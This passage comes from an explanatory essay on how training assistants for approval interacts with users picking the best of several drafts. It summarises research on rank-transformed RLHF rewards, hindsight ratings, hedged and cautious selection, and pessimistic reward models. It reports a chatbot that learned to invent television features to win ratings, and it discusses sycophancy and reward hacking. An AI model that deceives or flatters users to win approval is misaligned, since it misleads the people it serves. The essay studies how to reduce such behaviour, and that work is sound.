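Ordinary training tries to improve a single draft. If users will pick the best of four, the developer might prefer a generator that writes an excellent draft now and then, since the weaker ones will be discarded anyway. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, prove that one can find the ideal generator for any known method of live selection by running ordinary RLHF on a suitably altered reward. Their practical version has three steps:

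1. Sample 100 drafts per request from the starting model, and replace each new draft's score by its rank u among them, from 0 to 1.
2. Transform the rank. For a pick among four, e^(10u) works well.
3. Train with a KL penalty as usual, using the transformed rank as the reward.

The top tenth of drafts covers 63% of the range of e^(10u), so training mainly affects how often the generator writes one of the best drafts, and treats poor and middling drafts almost alike.

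Balashankar and colleagues compared the best of four drafts from each trained model with the best of four from the starting model. At similar KL divergence, their method won up to 3% more often than the strongest alternative on helpful dialogue and up to 8% more often on summaries. The comparisons were scored by a larger model, which matched human preferences about 77% of the time. The developer doesn't need to know exactly how many drafts users will compare, because the transformations designed for two and four drafts also beat the other methods with 32.

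None of this corrects a wrong score, because ranking the drafts keeps their order and a draft that the reward model overrates stays overrated. Ranks do help against heavy tails, since an extremely high score counts for no more than first place, and Balashankar and colleagues report less reward hacking when they train on ranks. But the transformation then puts most of the pressure on the top-ranked drafts, where extremal error is usually worst.

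The earlier example of a score that misjudges only the top tenth shows the danger. The table compares an untrained generator with three ways of using the same 0.15 nats in training. The last row uses a transformation that Balashankar and colleagues designed for the opposite problem, an attacker who retries until the model gives a harmful answer. This transformation mainly makes the worst drafts rarer.

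| Reward used in training | Quality of first draft | Quality of best of four | Proxy rank of best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Rank, u | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Weighted to the top, e^(10u) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Weighted to the bottom, −e^(−10u) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

Training with the user's pick in view, which weights the reward to the top, gives the chosen draft the highest proxy rank but also the lowest quality. Weighting the reward to the bottom improves the first draft as much as ordinary training does and leaves the user's pick as good as it was before. If the score were accurate throughout, top-weighting would be the best choice for users who pick. A developer who trusts the score to identify bad advice, but not to distinguish good advice from merely charming advice, has reason to prefer bottom-weighting.

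### Ratings given after the outcome

Another approach is to make training and live choice err in different ways. Liang and colleagues, whose chatbot learned to invent 8K televisions, also trained a version on *hindsight*. A simulated customer talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy, and a language model then simulated the outcome, such as whether the television had the required resolution. The customer rated the service only after learning the outcome, so inventing a feature no longer improves the rating.

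Each of 200 recruited participants then shopped with one of the two chatbots and rated it after deciding whether to buy. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
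| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (wish to return the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test of first impressions would have found these chatbots equally good. Even more important for live choice, first ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005), but not significantly among those who used the other (p = 0.47). If the same holds among several drafts for one person, training on hindsight improves the drafts and also makes her favourite more likely to be a good one. The study doesn't test that, since each participant used one chatbot and saw no alternatives.

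Shopping is an easy case, however, because a television's resolution is a settled fact. Nobody can simulate with much confidence whether the nurse's partner will find work. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations, but they argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the user. For example, the assistant couldn't improve the simulated year in the new city by describing the city more warmly.

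The simulation's mistakes may still favour one kind of advice. If it is too optimistic about moving, training will produce assistants that recommend moving. This does less harm if the nurse doesn't share the mistake, because separate errors don't build up as shared ones do. But language models learn from what people write, and may well share their optimism about moving. Training on hindsight also did not remove sycophancy. On a standard test where lower is better, the score was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight.

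A product can also change what the user judges by. It might show the rent, the commute and the partner's job prospects beside every draft, so that warmth counts for less in her choice. In the example where raters and user both overvalue agreeableness, her pick lowered quality. If seeing this information made her give agreeableness half as much weight, her pick would instead raise quality from 0.49 to 0.82. The information helps only if she uses it, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators made little use of the story they had.

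### Choosing less greedily

Whoever makes the live choice could also favor the highest-scoring output less strongly, as in soft best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls this *hedging* and provides a procedure, HedgeTune, for deciding how much to hedge. The developer collects proxy and true scores for a sample of outputs, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and calculates the average true score at each strength of selection. For soft best-of-n, selection is strong enough once proxy rank and true score have zero covariance among the selected outputs, because favoring higher-ranked outputs more strongly then no longer raises the average true score.

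A developer can use the same test to check whether users can still gain from choosing among drafts after training, without estimating nats or the peak. A mild preference for the more appealing drafts raises quality if approval and true quality still have a positive covariance among the trained generator's drafts, and lowers it if the covariance is negative.

To measure the benefit of hedging, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%, where true reward fell as the proxy rose. Hedging gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, but only with about 50 or more candidates. Four ordinary drafts are far fewer than that, but picking among four drafts from a generator that reproduces best-of-16 is equivalent to picking among 64, so hedging could help there.

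Where true scores aren't available, the researchers suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model as judge. That deals with imitation error, but if the judge scores encouragement as highly as the nurse does, the procedure will tune the selection to that shared preference. A developer can't ask the nurse to pick her favourite only most of the time, but showing her fewer drafts is the nearest equivalent. In the early-peak example, after best-of-16 training, a choice among four drafts lowers quality by 0.04, and a choice between two lowers it by less than 0.01.

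One can instead build the caution into the reward model. Xu and colleagues start from an ordinary reward model and repeatedly let it pick the best of 64 outputs. They then adjust it to score these picks lower relative to ordinary outputs, while still requiring it to predict human comparisons. This tends to remove only the high scores that the comparisons don't support. When the researchers reranked summaries with the adjusted model, its top choices beat human-written summaries more often at every number of candidates they tried.

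| Candidates | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

The ordinary model's results were still improving at 128 candidates, so the table shows that the pessimistic model selects better, not that it prevents overoptimization. In reinforcement learning the advantage nearly vanished, with 40.8% for the pessimistic model against 40.2% for the ordinary one with a KL penalty. In direct comparisons with six other methods, the judge preferred the pessimistic version's summaries between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time. The clearest benefit of pessimism is that training no longer collapses without the penalty, which could matter if a second selection adds distance that no penalty controls. But pessimism only discounts scores that lack evidence. If raters consistently rewarded flattery,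 their comparisons contain plenty of evidence for it, and a pessimistic reward model will still score it highly.

Huang and colleagues apply similar caution at the moment of choice. Their algorithm penalizes a selection for concentrating on outputs that the generator rarely writes. Wachi and colleagues use the same kind of penalty, and give the resulting rule as

new probability = old probability × max(0, (score − λ) / β)

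where β sets the degree of caution and λ is the cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose four drafts score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and β is 1. Best-of-four always takes the last. The cautious rule takes it 58% of the time, the third draft 33%, the second 8% and the first never. As long as the scores have a limited range, no output can become more than 1 + range/β times as likely as before, however many candidates there are.

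Huang and colleagues prove that their cautious algorithm's worst-case result is within a constant factor of the best any method can achieve, and that extra candidates don't make it worse. On the school mathematics problems where best-of-n eventually lowered accuracy, the algorithm's accuracy levelled off. It may need many candidates to work well. Xu and colleagues got a low win rate from it with 64 candidates and suspect that this was too few, since the original experiments used 8,192.

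Cautious selection can do worse than ordinary selection when the score is good. With the better of the two reward models that Wachi and colleagues tested, ordinary selection among 256 responses chose an unsafe one 6.8% of the time, and cautious selection 8.7%. They also point out that cautious selection can keep errors from growing but can't remove those already among the candidates, a limit that applies to stacking in general. If training has made 95% of the nurse's drafts agreeable, the most cautious possible selection picks a draft at random, and that draft will be agreeable 95% of the time.

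### Drafts from a less tuned generator

A product can draw its drafts from more than one generator. For example, it could show the nurse one draft from the fully trained model and three from an earlier version with less approval training. If each version reproduces best-of-m for some m, the probability that all four drafts rank at u or lower is u raised to the sum of their four values of m. The numbers of options therefore add, instead of multiplying as they do when every draft comes from one trained generator.

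The table uses the early-peak example again. One draft always comes from a best-of-16 generator, and the rows differ in where the other three come from.

| Source of the other three drafts | Equivalent original drafts | Quality of a random draft from the four | Quality of the user's favourite | Chance that the favourite is one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 64 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 75% |
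| Best-of-5 | 31 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 48% |
| Original generator | 19 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 16% |

Drafts from the original generator keep the total within budget, but mostly because users rarely choose them, and a user who skims and takes one at random does far worse than before. The best-of-5 version is a better source because its drafts are only slightly worse on average and it offers the nurse a real choice. It also avoids the difficulty with a joint budget, because the product can show the fully trained draft first and the others only to people who ask for alternatives.

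The training that teaches a model to please people often also teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, so an earlier version may lack abilities that a developer can't leave out. It may be easier to train a separate generator for the alternatives with a reward that mostly penalises bad drafts, which removes them without favouring the most appealing ones.

Deliberate variety is a less certain remedy. The earlier calculations on spread showed that more varied drafts increase the pressure a user's choice exerts, and if the drafts vary mainly in warmth, she will choose a warmer one. Variety helps when the drafts differ in something she can judge and the raters could not. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that no selection method can avoid, and this bound depends on how common suitable drafts are. If only a fraction p of the generator's drafts suit someone in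 the nurse's position, the coverage measure C, relative to a generator that writes only suitable drafts, is 1/p. If training cuts that fraction from 4% to 1%, C rises from 25 to 100, and with the same reward-model error the worst-case loss doubles. A generator that first asked whether her partner could move, or wrote one draft for each answer, would make suitable drafts more common without making any of them more flattering.
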